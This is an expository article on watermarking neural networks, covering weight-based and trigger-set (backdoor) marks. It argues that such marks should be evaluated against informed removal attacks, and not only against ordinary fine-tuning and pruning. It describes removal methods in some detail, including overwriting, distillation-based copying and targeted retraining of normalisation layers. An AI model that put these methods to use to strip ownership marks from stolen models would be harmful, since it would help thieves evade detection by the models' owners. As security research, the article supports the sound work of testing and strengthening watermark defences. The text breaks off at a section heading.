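# Testing neural-network watermarks against deliberate removal, and not only against fine-tuning and pruning

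## What a neural-network watermark is and how it is read

A neural-network watermark is information that a model's owner deliberately puts into the model to recognise copies later. The owner's watermarked model is called the marked model. Publishers had long hidden watermarks in images, audio and video. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), and believed they were the first to try.

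A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "automobile", through a long series of multiplications and additions. Most of the numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters, and a large network has millions or billions of them. A training program sets their values by computing a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on known examples, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, which can take weeks on expensive hardware, but the result is a file of numbers that can be copied for almost nothing.

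### Disputes over a suspect copy

*Protecting deep learning models using watermarking*, an IBM patent (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), describes the typical case. A company builds a model and sells access to it as an online service. An insider leaks the file, or malware steals it, and a competitor opens a service that performs about as well. The company suspects that the competitor is using a copy of its model, but it can see only the answers the service returns. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) instead considers a customer who buys a model lawfully and then passes it on in breach of the licence. An owner with many customers may also want to know which of them leaked the file, so Uchida and colleagues suggested putting a different mark in each customer's copy.

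Public disputes over copied models have become common, though the largest concern a model's answers rather than its file. In July 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its model Kimi K3 by large-scale copying from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (The News International, *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable*, 2026). *Kimi a-t-il copié Anthropic ?* (Bada, 2026) objected that the accusation came from only one side and held up poorly under technical scrutiny. Three months later, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported similar allegations about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

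Two teams working on the same task can independently arrive at similar models, so similar performance does not settle whether one model was copied from the other. A watermark is supposed to provide better evidence because it is a feature with no use for the task, which an independently trained model would share only by chance.

How the owner looks for that feature depends on their access to the suspect model. In white-box reading, the owner or a court-appointed expert has the model's file and can inspect its weights and the intermediate values it computes. In black-box reading, the owner can only send inputs and look at the final outputs, like any customer of the service. The two main families of watermark differ mainly in which kind of access they need.

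### Marks in the weights

A weight watermark needs white-box access. Uchida and colleagues worked with image classifiers built from convolutional layers. Each layer contains filters, which are small blocks of weights that slide across the image and respond to local patterns. A layer with $L$ filters, each $S$ by $S$ in size and $D$ deep, holds $S \times S \times D \times L$ weights.

To embed a watermark, the owner first averages the layer's $L$ filters position by position, which leaves $M = S \times S \times D$ numbers, and lists them as a vector $w$. The owner uses an average because it doesn't depend on the order of the filters, which anyone can shuffle without changing what the network computes, as long as they rearrange the next layer to match. In the main experiment, the layer had 64 filters of size 3 by 3 by 64, so averaging reduced 36,864 weights to a $w$ of 576 entries.

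Next the owner chooses a message of $T$ bits, $b_1, \dots, b_T$, and fills a secret table $X$, with $T$ rows and $M$ columns, with random numbers from the standard normal distribution. Each row of $X$ serves one bit. To read bit $j$, the owner multiplies the entries of row $j$ by the matching entries of $w$ and adds up the products. This sum is the projection of $w$ onto the row, and its sign gives the bit:

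$$\hat{b}_j = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i X_{ji} w_i \ge 0, \qquad \hat{b}_j = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

In a network without the watermark, about half of the signs match any given message by chance. Uchida and colleagues applied the rule to a trained but unmarked network and found 53% of the bits wrong. The bit accuracy, the share of bits read correctly, was 47%, about what guessing gives.

To make the signs agree with the message, the owner adds a term to the loss during training:

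$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w)$$

$$E_R(w) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \Big( b_j \log y_j + (1 - b_j) \log (1 - y_j) \Big), \qquad y_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i X_{ji} w_i\Big)$$

$E_0$ is the ordinary loss for the task. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $y_j$ is a soft version of the bit. It is close to 1 when the projection is large and positive, and close to 0 when the projection is large and negative. $E_R$ is high when a soft bit is far from the bit the owner wants, and it shrinks as the projections move to the correct side of zero. The constant $\lambda$, which Uchida and colleagues set to 0.01, controls how much $E_R$ counts relative to $E_0$. Training changes the weights but not $X$.

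As a toy example, suppose the four current weights are $w = (0.1,\ 0.3,\ -0.1,\ 0.2)$, the secret rows are $X_1 = (1,\ -1,\ 2,\ 1)$ and $X_2 = (-1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 1)$, and the two-bit message is 10.

- The projection onto $X_1$ is $0.1 - 0.3 - 0.2 + 0.2 = -0.2$, which reads as 0. The projection onto $X_2$ is $-0.1 + 0.6 - 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6$, which reads as 1. The weights spell 01, and both bits are wrong.
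- The soft bits are $y_1 \approx 0.45$ and $y_2 \approx 0.65$, so $E_R \approx 1.84$. The slope of $E_R$ with respect to the weights is $(y_1 - 1)X_1 + (y_2 - 0)X_2$, or about $(-1.20,\ 1.84,\ -0.45,\ 0.10)$.
- One training step subtracts 0.2 times this slope, and the weights become roughly $(0.34,\ -0.07,\ -0.01,\ 0.18)$.
- The projections are now about $0.57$ and $-0.31$. The weights spell 10, and $E_R$ has dropped to about 1.0.

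In real training, the task loss also changes the weights that carry the message, but the two objectives are easy to reconcile. Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits in a network while training it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They recovered every bit correctly, and the test error was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% without the watermark. When they instead wrote the message into a finished network without regard for the task, the error had risen to 10.57% by the time all the bits read correctly.

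According to *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, a large network has far more weights than its task requires, so many different settings of the weights perform about equally well. The paper's slides show the loss as a landscape with many valleys of nearly equal depth, some of which read as 00 and others as 01, 10 or 11. Ordinary training can end in any of these valleys, but the extra term in the loss steers it into one that reads as the chosen message.

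A layer can hold only a limited number of watermark bits. Uchida and colleagues advised using fewer bits than there are entries in $w$, because they saw the test error or the embedding loss rise beyond that point. That advice is somewhat cautious. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) lists error-free messages of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 bits in layers where $w$ had 576, 1,152 and 2,304 entries, and heavy errors at the next size listed for the two smaller layers. These results fit the mathematics, since each bit fixes only the sign of a projection, and $M$ numbers can usually satisfy up to about $2M$ random sign conditions.

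The table $X$ works as a key because someone without it does not know which sums to take. Its randomness also helps hide the mark. When Uchida and colleagues instead stored each bit in a single entry of $w$, many weights grew conspicuously large, and the test error rose slightly, to 8.21%.

*DeepSigns* (Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) moved the message from the weights to the activations, the intermediate values a network computes as it processes an input. The model's owner feeds secret images from chosen classes into the network, averages the activations in one layer, and reads bits from the averages with a random table and a threshold, much as above. The white-box version still requires access to the model's internals, so it is grouped here with the weight watermarks, although the weights carry the mark only indirectly.

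### Marks in secret input-output pairs

A trigger-set watermark suits black-box reading. The owner prepares secret inputs, assigns each an output that other models are unlikely to give, and trains the model to produce those outputs. Security researchers call this technique a backdoor and usually treat it as a threat, because someone can tamper with training so that a model misbehaves on inputs of their choosing. The title of the paper by Adi and colleagues refers to making use of this weakness.

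One watermarking experiment used 100 abstract images, each with a randomly assigned class label, so a swirl of colours might be labelled "automobile". Every training batch included two of these images alongside ordinary examples, either from the start of training or in a further round of training on a finished model. To check a suspect service for the watermark, the owner sends it the 100 images and measures the share that come back with their assigned labels, which is called the trigger-set recall.

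| Model | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 trigger-set recall | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 trigger-set recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 93.42% | 7% | 74.01% | 1% |
| Marked from the start | 93.81% | 100% | 73.67% | 100% |
| Marked after training | 93.65% | 100% | 73.62% | 100% |

CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes, so luck produces fewer matches there. Both marked versions gave every secret label and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. The low figures in the first row matter as much as the high ones below them. If each match were an independent one-in-ten chance, an unrelated ten-class model would match half or more of the hundred labels less than once in $10^{23}$ tries. This gives the owner a wide range for the decision threshold, the recall above which to declare the mark present.

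*Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Zhang, Molloy and colleagues, 2018) describes a closely related method, developed at IBM, with three ways of making the secret inputs. The patent by Gu and colleagues, who also worked on the paper, gives examples of each. The owner can print the word "TEST" on photographs of cars and train the model to label them "airplane", while still labeling cars without the word as cars. The owner can instead use images unrelated to the task, such as a handwritten "1", and label those "airplane", or add a fixed pattern of random noise to ordinary photographs. The stamped cars resemble the model's everyday inputs, so the network has to process them using much of the same computation, whereas the handwritten digit is very different from those inputs, as are the abstract images of Adi and colleagues.

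All of this is possible because neural networks have spare capacity, which weight watermarks also rely on. Li, Tondi and Barni (2020), in *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*, attribute it to the ability of neural networks to fit arbitrary labels. A network with enough weights can memorise answers that follow no rule. A hundred arbitrary image-label pairs add little to the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. Abstract images also help because they have no correct label, so the owner can choose their labels without contradicting anything the model needs to know about photographs.

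A matching set of pairs does not prove who owns the model, because anybody could run strange images through someone else's model, write down the labels, and present the list as their own secret. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment beforehand, which hides the pairs but prevents the owner from changing them. In a dispute, the owner reveals the pairs to a judge, who checks them against the commitment and then queries the suspect model. The judge has to be trustworthy, because anyone who learns the pairs can retrain the model on them to remove the watermark.

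### Messages and yes-or-no marks

Uchida's scheme uses a multi-bit watermark, a string of bits that anyone who holds $X$ can read without knowing it in advance. A message of $N$ bits can take $2^N$ values, enough to give each customer a different number and identify the one whose copy leaked. The schemes of Adi and Zhang are called zero-bit because they detect only whether one particular mark is present.

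The distinction between zero-bit and multi-bit marks only roughly matches the one between weight and trigger watermarks. An owner can always use a multi-bit mark as a zero-bit one by checking whether enough of its bits agree with the expected message. Reading a multi-bit message from only a model's final answers is harder, and Li, Wang and Barni found that most black-box schemes are zero-bit. This favours weight watermarks for an owner who wants to trace which of many customers leaked a model, provided the leaked file is ever found.

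### What people ordinarily do to models

Few models stay as released, because lawful users alter them for reasons unrelated to the watermark. Robustness is the watermark's ability to survive these ordinary changes, and it is separate from security, which is the ability to withstand someone who deliberately tries to defeat the watermark.

**Fine-tuning** continues the training of an existing model on new data, usually to adapt it to a related task. It needs much less computation and far fewer examples than training from scratch. It may change all the weights or only those in the last layers. People often replace the final layers, so Uchida and colleagues placed their watermark in a convolutional layer deeper inside the network.

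**Pruning** sets weights to zero, typically those with an absolute value below some threshold, so that the model uses less memory and computation on a phone or an embedded device. Many weights can be removed before accuracy drops. Uchida and colleagues cite earlier compression work on two image classifiers, with pruning rates in the convolutional layers of 16% to 65% for AlexNet and 42% to 78% for VGGNet.

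**Quantisation** stores each weight with less precision, for example as one of 256 levels instead of a 32-bit number. That makes the model a quarter of the size, and it often runs faster. Every weight shifts slightly, to the nearest level.

**Distillation** trains a second network, normally a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of the first, again to get a cheaper model with most of the original's ability. Unlike the other three operations, it need not carry over any of the original weights, because the new network can start from random values and learn only from the first network's outputs. An owner can distil its own model, and Uchida and colleagues used a form of distillation to embed a mark when they had no labelled data. Someone with only customer access can also distil a model by collecting its answers and training on them. Doing this without permission is called model extraction,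 which Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have been accused of.

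## Ordinary operations and deliberate removal are different tests

Engineers who watermarked images, audio and video distinguished robustness from security more than a decade before anyone watermarked a neural network. Robustness is a watermark's ability to survive ordinary use. For example, a customer might compress a photograph to save space. Compression discards fine detail and may damage the watermark, though the customer isn't trying to remove it and may not know it is there. Security is a watermark's ability to resist deliberate attack, such as by a pirate who collects marked images to work out what the watermark looks like and then strips it out. Doërr and Dugelay, in *Collusion Issue in Video Watermarking*, associate robustness with regular customers and security with "hackers whose well-thought-out goal is to defeat the system".

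Customers mostly apply the same few operations, such as filtering, compression and noise reduction, so a designer can list them in advance. A pirate learns something about a particular watermark and builds an attack around it. Besides removing a mark, the pirate may want to copy a valid one onto somebody else's picture.

Security therefore needs its own measure. Engineers measure robustness by how much distortion a mark tolerates. Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005), in *Watermarking security part I*, measured security by how many marked items an attacker must observe to estimate the secret key. A mark can do well on robustness and badly on security. With one common image scheme, an attacker who can run the detector can defeat the mark in roughly as many tries as there are values carrying it, so a few thousand tries would defeat a mark spread over a few thousand values.

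By the mid-2000s, researchers in media watermarking had benchmarks for compression and filtering, but according to Doërr and Dugelay, almost nobody had studied attackers who exploit what they know about the system. Early attempts to use watermarks for copy control partly failed, and many companies cut their spending on such uses. Early research on neural-network watermarks also paid little attention to such attackers.

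### From 2017 to 2026

When Uchida and colleagues proposed their weight watermark in 2017, they listed two "expected attack types", fine-tuning and model compression. They considered fine-tuning the most feasible attack because it saves people the burden of training a network, which is a reason to fine-tune any model, whether or not it is watermarked. They also listed a separate security requirement that unauthorised people should not be able to access, read or modify the watermark. Neither fine-tuning nor compression is designed to violate that requirement.

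A year later, Adi and colleagues demanded much more. They defined a property called unremovability as a game:

1. The owner trains a model and marks it.
2. An adversary, who knows that the mark exists and which algorithm embedded it, receives the marked model and the public part of the owner's key.
3. The adversary returns another model, and wins if it is about as accurate as the original and the owner's check no longer finds the mark.

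A scheme is unremovable if no adversary with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible chance of winning. The time limit is necessary because anyone with unlimited time and data can train a new model without the mark. This definition is demanding, and experiments can test only a few of the adversaries it covers.

Rouhani and colleagues, also in 2018, included a deliberate attack called overwriting in the standard tests for their scheme DeepSigns. The attacker embeds a second watermark with the same method but a different key, to try to make the first one unreadable. Because the attacker knows the method, though not the owner's key, overwriting is already an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the watermarking method.

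In November of that year the same laboratory published *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (Chen, Darvish Rouhani and colleagues, 2018), for which they overwrote Uchida's mark with messages of different lengths. When the attacker's message had as many bits as there were weights carrying the mark, 31% of the owner's bits came out wrong. At three times that length, 51% did, which is no better than guessing. DeepSigns lost no bits at any length they tried. The designers of DeepSigns ran this comparison, so it needs outside support. The 2021 survey by Li and colleagues provides some, as it also reports a large error after a second 256-bit message is written over Uchida's. *BlackMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rouhani and Koushanfar, 2019) then proposed a multi-bit trigger-set watermark and named the same three attacks: fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting.

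Deliberate attacks were thus in the literature from 2018, and by 2019 researchers were also publishing work devoted entirely to breaking watermarks. The survey by Li and colleagues describes several of these attacks. One uses the statistics of a model's weights to find a watermark in them, then overwrites it. Another fine-tunes the model on a schedule designed to make it forget its secret inputs.

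In the same survey, Li and colleagues reviewed the attacks that published schemes claimed to resist. They observed that most were "operations commonly carried out on DNN" (deep neural networks), such as fine-tuning and pruning, done without any aim of removing a mark. They saw attention turning towards security but still listed deliberate attacks among the open problems. The observation fits some of their own earlier work. In December 2020, Li and colleagues began describing their spread-transform scheme with a "security model", then considered two kinds of modification under robustness, fine-tuning and pruning.

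Two large comparisons followed. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, objected that researchers had validated each scheme "in isolation against a relatively small set of attacks". Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, made the same complaint about trigger-set watermarks and broke all 11 schemes they tried. Barni, Pérez-González and Tondi (2021), in *DNN Watermarking*, stressed that designers need an appropriate security model for adversaries who want to remove the watermark.

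Practice changed unevenly after that. In *ROSE*, Kallas and Furon (2022) treated robustness and security as two requirements and criticised earlier methods for failing to meet both. *TATTOOED* (2022) describes an adversary who suspects a mark and uses "state-of-the-art watermark-removal techniques", but its examples are fine-tuning and pruning, although dedicated attacks had existed for years. In December 2024, *Neural Dehydration* still said that most evaluations of black-box marks relied on "moderate attacks or unrealistic settings".

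Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2026) made the same complaint in *On the Vulnerabilities and Data-Free Removal of Watermarks in Batch Normalization Layers*, which examined marks for federated learning, where several data owners train one model together without sharing their data. They found that many designers still test only against blind attacks, which are general changes to a model made without regard to how the mark works. Their examples include three schemes from 2025 and 2026, FedMLC, AnonymTracker and ZK-Trace, for which fine-tuning and pruning were the baseline attacks. Their own targeted attack reduced bit accuracy to about the level of guessing on two older schemes of the same family. Other recent designs do assume a hostile user. In 2025, for example, the same two researchers proposed a black-box mark meant to resist collusion, in which several participants combine what they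 hold to defeat the mark.

### Conflicting uses of the two words

A reader cannot tell from the word "robust" or "secure" which tests a scheme has passed, because researchers define the words differently.

| Source | Robustness | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Surviving fine-tuning and compression | Keeping unauthorised people from accessing, reading or modifying the mark |
| Rouhani and colleagues | Surviving fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting | Leaving no trace from which someone could detect the mark |
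| Chen and colleagues, on BlackMarks | Surviving fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting | Resisting brute-force attacks, detection and removal |
| Li and colleagues, in the 2021 survey | Surviving the common operations | Surviving intentional attacks, unless the attack badly damages the model |

DeepSigns could count as "robust" partly because it withstood an informed attacker, while its "security" concerned only whether the mark was visible. Under the survey's definitions, overwriting belongs to security. *Structural Watermarking to Deep Neural Networks via Network Channel Pruning* (2021) defines robustness as the probability of recovering the mark after either a normal transformation or a removal attack. The survey is also inconsistent, since its paragraph on robust marks first includes malicious changes under robustness and a few sentences later reserves them for security.

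A summary table may list two watermarking schemes as "robust" even though one survived only fine-tuning and the other also survived overwriting. A buyer who reads only that label would treat the two as equivalent.

### What eleven schemes had faced

Lee and colleagues checked the original papers on 11 trigger-set schemes to see which of six attacks the researchers had run. The schemes included Adi's, the three from IBM and the black-box version of DeepSigns. They report that all six attacks already existed when each scheme was proposed.

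| Attack | What the adversary does | Schemes tested, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Continues training the stolen model | 8 |
| Pruning | Sets some of its weights to zero | 8 |
| Ownership piracy | Adds a trigger set of their own | 4 |
| Ambiguity | Invents fake secret inputs that happen to give the claimed outputs | 4 |
| Evasion | Detects the owner's secret inputs when they arrive | 3 |
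| Model stealing | Trains a new model on the marked model's outputs | 1 |

Ten of the 11 schemes had been tested against at most three of the six attacks, and one of those ten against none. The eleventh, designed to entangle the secret inputs with the ordinary training data, had been tested against five. Adi's scheme, despite its strong definition, had been tested against two, fine-tuning and ownership piracy.

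Of the table's 28 positive entries, 16 are for fine-tuning and pruning. Another eight are for ownership piracy and ambiguity, which Lee and colleagues consider unnecessary to test separately because both can leave the owner's mark in place. Only the remaining four, across three schemes, are for attempts to defeat a mark by a method other than fine-tuning or pruning.

The paper contradicts itself on model stealing. It states in the text that no previous study had evaluated such an attack, but its table lists an evaluation for the entangled scheme. The table is more likely to be right, since the paper elsewhere describes that scheme as trained to withstand model stealing. Work outside the 11 schemes had also covered the attack. The survey by Li and colleagues reports tests of DAWN, a system built specifically to mark models that outsiders train from a service's answers.

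Lee and colleagues also wrote that earlier studies had overlooked adaptive attacks. That is a little too harsh on DeepSigns and BlackMarks, which both consider an attacker who knows the method and tries to overwrite the mark. But this attacker makes little use of that knowledge, just repeating the owner's procedure with another key. The earlier studies had not considered an attacker who uses knowledge of the method to find a mark's weaknesses.

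### Kerckhoffs's principle

The assumption that the attacker is knowledgeable comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that nobody can realistically keep an encryption method secret for years, so a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows everything about its design except the key. For Uchida's watermark, this means the attacker knows how the owner reads the bits but does not have the secret table. For Adi's, the attacker knows how the owner built the trigger set but does not have the images or labels.

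Watermarking methods are hard to keep secret for much the same reasons as ciphers. Uchida and colleagues published their code with their paper, and an owner who adopts a well-studied scheme is adopting a public one. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González point out that in federated learning, the likely attackers have probably agreed to the defence and may have embedded their own marks.

Inspecting a marked model can also reveal how it was watermarked. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González examined batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's intermediate values. The scaling factors in these layers normally stay positive, but many had turned negative in models with a watermark hidden there. Anyone with the model file could see this by plotting the factors.

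Nobody can measure how much protection a secret method gives, and Cayre and colleagues concluded for that reason that an owner cannot rely on it. The strength of a key is easier to calculate. For example, a hundred images with one of ten labels each can be labelled in $10^{100}$ different ways. Nobody can similarly calculate the chance that a competitor learns the method from a paper or by hiring an engineer who knows it.

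A thief who knows the watermarking method can also practice removing the mark. The thief normally cannot tell whether an attack on the stolen model has worked, because checking requires the owner's key. But the thief can train another model, mark it with a new key, and try removal procedures until one erases the mark. That procedure then has a good chance of working on the stolen model.

Cayre and colleagues describe the expert who assesses a scheme as playing a pirate who has somehow got hold of the algorithm. Such a test may make a watermark look worse than it would prove in use, since many real thieves may be ignorant or lazy. Kerckhoffs's principle also allows an owner to keep the method secret as an extra obstacle. But that secrecy is not evidence of security, because one leak or one careful look at the weights can remove the obstacle.

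The line between method and key is not always clear. In their survey, Li and colleagues note that an attacker who knows which layers hold a weight watermark can mount a stronger attack, so an owner might want to treat the choice of layer as part of the key. This adds little protection, because a network has few layers compared with the number of possible keys, and an attacker can attack every layer. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González did so to avoid assuming that the attacker knew the watermark's location.

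### Intent, knowledge and the choice of procedure

Doërr and Dugelay separated customers from hackers largely by their intent. Cayre and colleagues thought this was not enough. Compressing an image to remove a watermark produces the same file as compressing it to save space, if the settings are the same. A compression test is therefore evidence about robustness whatever the intent.

How someone arrives at the procedure is a better guide for an evaluator. Let $M$ be the marked model, $b$ the bit accuracy or trigger-set recall that the owner reads from a model, and $\tau$ the decision threshold. Robustness is a statement about a typical operation $o$ from the collection $\mathcal{O}$ of things people ordinarily do to models:

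$$\Pr_{o \sim \mathcal{O}}\big[\, b(o(M)) \ge \tau \,\big] \approx 1$$

Security is a statement about the worst procedure in a much larger collection $\mathcal{A}$, which contains everything an attacker can afford that leaves the model useful:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \, b(a(M)) \ge \tau$$

A few hundred fine-tuning runs with realistic settings can give a good estimate of how often a watermark survives ordinary fine-tuning. Security against deliberate removal can't be estimated the same way, because a failed attack rules out only that attack. But a single effective attack is decisive, and Lee and colleagues count a scheme as broken once one exists. An attacker can also use any ordinary operation that keeps the model useful, so a mark that often fails robustness tests is also insecure. Passing those tests doesn't establish that a mark is secure.

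Fine-tuning at a high learning rate, which moves the weights further at each training step, can be ordinary use or an attack. A customer whose task is very different from the original may have good reason to choose a high rate, and a watermark that disappears at rates customers really use is not robust. An attacker chooses the rate, and which weights to apply it to, for the effect on the watermark.

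Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González tested both ordinary fine-tuning and deliberate removal on an image classifier with 89.6% accuracy and a watermark in its normalisation layers. They first fine-tuned the whole model on one participant's data with the original training settings, which left 95% of the watermark's bits readable and reduced the model's accuracy to 79.7%. They then retrained only the normalisation layers, at a hundred times the original rate, which reduced bit accuracy to 76% and left the model's accuracy at 86.5%. Both procedures are fine-tuning, but the second damaged the watermark more and the model less because the researchers chose it to target the layers that held the watermark.

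A company that distils a large model into a cheaper one to save money can destroy a watermark without intending to or knowing that it exists. Someone who copies a rival's service may use the same procedure and know equally little about the mark, so neither intent nor knowledge reliably separates the two cases. They differ in the range of choices an evaluator has to cover. For licensed users, the evaluator can test the student networks and data that such users normally have. For a copier, the evaluator has to vary the queries, the student network and the training schedule to find the combination that removes the mark with the least loss of accuracy.

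*Structural Watermarking to Deep Neural Networks via Network Channel Pruning* concedes that distillation can remove its mark, which lies in the number of channels the network keeps in each layer. It plays down the threat, arguing that distillation often needs so much data and computation that the adversary might as well train a new model. The argument has some force, since a thief gains nothing from a removal that takes as many resources as training the original model. *TATTOOED* builds this condition into its threat model, where the adversary wins only by removing the mark with fewer resources than the owner used. But the resources distillation needs should be measured, because it uses the marked model's answers in place of human labels, and someone short of labelled data may find it much easier than training from scratch.

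*ClearMark* (2023) describes one adversary who continues training on data similar to the original "in the hope of removing" the mark, and another who prunes weights for the same purpose. Both suspect a mark and want it gone, but they do the same things to the model as an ordinary customer. Testing against them therefore gives no more evidence than an ordinary fine-tuning or pruning test, even though the threat model calls them adversaries. The same paper also considers an informed adversary who uses the embedding technique itself to manipulate the existing mark. Testing against this adversary does test security, because knowledge of the method has shaped the procedure.

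For each test, evaluators should check whether anyone chose the procedure for its effect on the watermark. If nobody did, the result concerns robustness, even if the paper calls the procedure an attack.

### When robustness is enough

Some owners face nobody who wants to remove their watermark. According to Doërr and Dugelay, security becomes an issue when the party that embeds a mark depends on it and the people who hold the marked item want to remove it. Without the second condition, they write, security requirements are superfluous. Their example is a mark that carries useful information, such as annotations, which a user would lose by damaging the mark.

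A company that marks its models to keep track of its own versions is in a similar position. Its engineers fine-tune, prune and quantise the models, and later want to know which release a file came from. They gain nothing by erasing the mark. Fine-tuning and pruning tests with the settings these engineers use are therefore enough for the company, and searching for the strongest attack would be wasted effort.

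Ownership disputes are different because the person holding the copy has a strong reason to remove the mark. Early in their survey, Li and colleagues write that most applications considered so far call for a robust mark, and that security may be needed in specific cases. At the end, however, they give intellectual property protection as an example of a security-critical application in which designers cannot rule out an informed adversary. The second statement should guide most evaluations, because nearly all the schemes they review have the stated purpose of protecting intellectual property.

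Imperfect security can still be worth having. Doërr and Dugelay observe that a film studio makes most of its sales of a new disc within a few months and does not much mind if somebody breaks the protection after a year. In practice, a mark is strong enough if breaking it costs more than acting legally. Uncertainty can also help the owner. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González argue that a thief who cannot check whether the mark is gone may be put off by the risk of exposure, as long as the chance of success is not too high. A published attack that works nearly every time removes that deterrent.

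An owner who relies on limited security also has to consider how long it must last. A software company can update an antivirus program when a new threat appears, but Doërr and Dugelay point out that nobody can update a watermark in copies already in circulation. The same applies to a leaked model file. Its mark has to withstand the attacks known on the day of the leak and any that researchers publish while the owner still cares about the copy.

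## Describing the attacker and deciding when a mark is gone

The result of a removal test depends on what the attacker starts with and what counts as success, so an evaluator needs to specify both before running any attack. Otherwise, the same surrogate model (the model the attacker ends up with) can count as a successful removal under one rule and a failed one under another.

### What the attacker starts with

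An evaluator can describe an attacker by access to the marked model, data, knowledge of the watermarking method, and computing power.

Someone with the model's file can edit its weights, while someone with only customer access has to train a new model on its answers. *SEW* (2026) reports that, for trigger-set watermarks, copying through queries takes a lot of data and training, whereas an attacker who can edit the file may need only a small amount of ordinary data. Anyone with the file can also query the model, as Lukas and colleagues note, so tests of a leaked model should include copying as well as editing. The evaluator has to specify the owner's access to the stolen model separately, because a thief who holds the whole file may offer the public only a query service. Lee and colleagues expect thieves to allow nothing more unless the dispute reaches court.

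An attacker needs data mainly to keep the surrogate model accurate. Lukas and colleagues distinguish labelled images from the same source as the owner's, unlabelled images from that source, and labelled images from elsewhere. Missing labels are a small obstacle because the attacker can get them by querying the marked model. The study capped correctly labelled images at a third of the training set, since an attacker with plenty of them could train a model without stealing one. But for copying attacks, it gave the attacker all the training images without their labels. Few real attackers would have all of these images, so the copying results assume an unusually well-supplied attacker.

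At the other extreme, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González studied an attacker with no data, who generates substitute images from statistics stored in the model. In one experiment, this attacker reduced bit accuracy to 52%, compared with 59% for an attacker who used real images, and the two surrogate models were almost equally accurate. They suspect that real images move the model back towards its original weights. An evaluator therefore can't assume the attacker with the most data is the most dangerous.

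Lee and colleagues tested two attackers who differ only in what they know. Both know that the stolen model carries a mark. The adaptive attacker also knows how the owner made the secret images, for example by printing a word on photographs. This attacker has neither the original photographs nor the finished images, but knows enough to make imitations.

Researchers disagree about whether to assume that the attacker has limited computing power. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025), which proposes a weight watermark called NeuralMark, assumes an attacker who has the original training data but limited computing power, because anyone with enough of both could train a new model instead of stealing one. Lukas and colleagues call such limits unrealistic, since renting the hardware to train a classifier on more than a million images cost only about $43. Both positions make sense within their own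 threat models, because the thief still lacks something needed for training, which is computing power in the first case and labelled data in the second. Lukas and colleagues also recorded how long each attack took compared with training from scratch, so readers who want a limit can apply one.

| Study | Access | Data | Knowledge | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukas and colleagues | File or queries, depending on the attack | Up to a third of the training set for editing; all its images, unlabelled, for copying | The scheme, but not its settings | Unlimited |
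| Lee and colleagues | File | Half the test set, plus images from other collections | That a mark exists; the adaptive attacker also knows the method | No stated limit |
| *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* | File | The original training set | Which layers hold the mark | Limited |
| Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González | File | None in the main attack | The method, but not the key | No stated limit |

### The security game

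Lukas and colleagues compared 11 schemes from nine papers. Seven were trigger-set marks, including Adi's and the three from IBM. Three were weight watermarks (Uchida's scheme, DeepSigns and the related DeepMarks), and one was DAWN, which marks models trained from a service's answers. The researchers tested the schemes on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. No scheme withstood all of their attacks, which edited the model, copied it, or altered incoming images before they reached the model.

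The researchers tried several settings for most schemes and attacks. An attack scored zero if it failed, and otherwise scored the accuracy of the surrogate model. They assumed that the owner would choose the settings that kept the attacker's best score lowest, and that the attacker would choose the best reply. A scheme therefore could not fail merely because the researchers had configured it badly, within the range of settings they tried.

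They defined the attacker's aim through a game, which is easiest to follow with a neutral referee:

1. The referee trains two unmarked models of good quality, gives one to the owner and keeps the other.
2. The owner embeds a mark in the first model, using a secret key.
3. The attacker gets access to this marked model and derives a surrogate model from it.
4. The referee picks either the surrogate or the unmarked model at random and hands it to the owner.
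5. The owner runs the watermark check to decide which one it is. The attacker wins if the owner is right no more than about half the time.

Let $r$ be the chance that the check finds a mark in the surrogate model, and $f$ the chance that it finds one in the unmarked model. The owner is then right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - f) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r - f).$$

An owner whose check finds a mark in everything has $r = f = 1$ and does no better than chance. This is an advantage over the unremovability game of Adi and colleagues, in which the owner only has to recognise the surrogate model and a separate requirement covers false accusations. The formula also implies that the attacker can leave some trace of the mark, as long as the owner's check accuses the surrogate model about as rarely as it accuses an unrelated one.

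### Two conditions for removal

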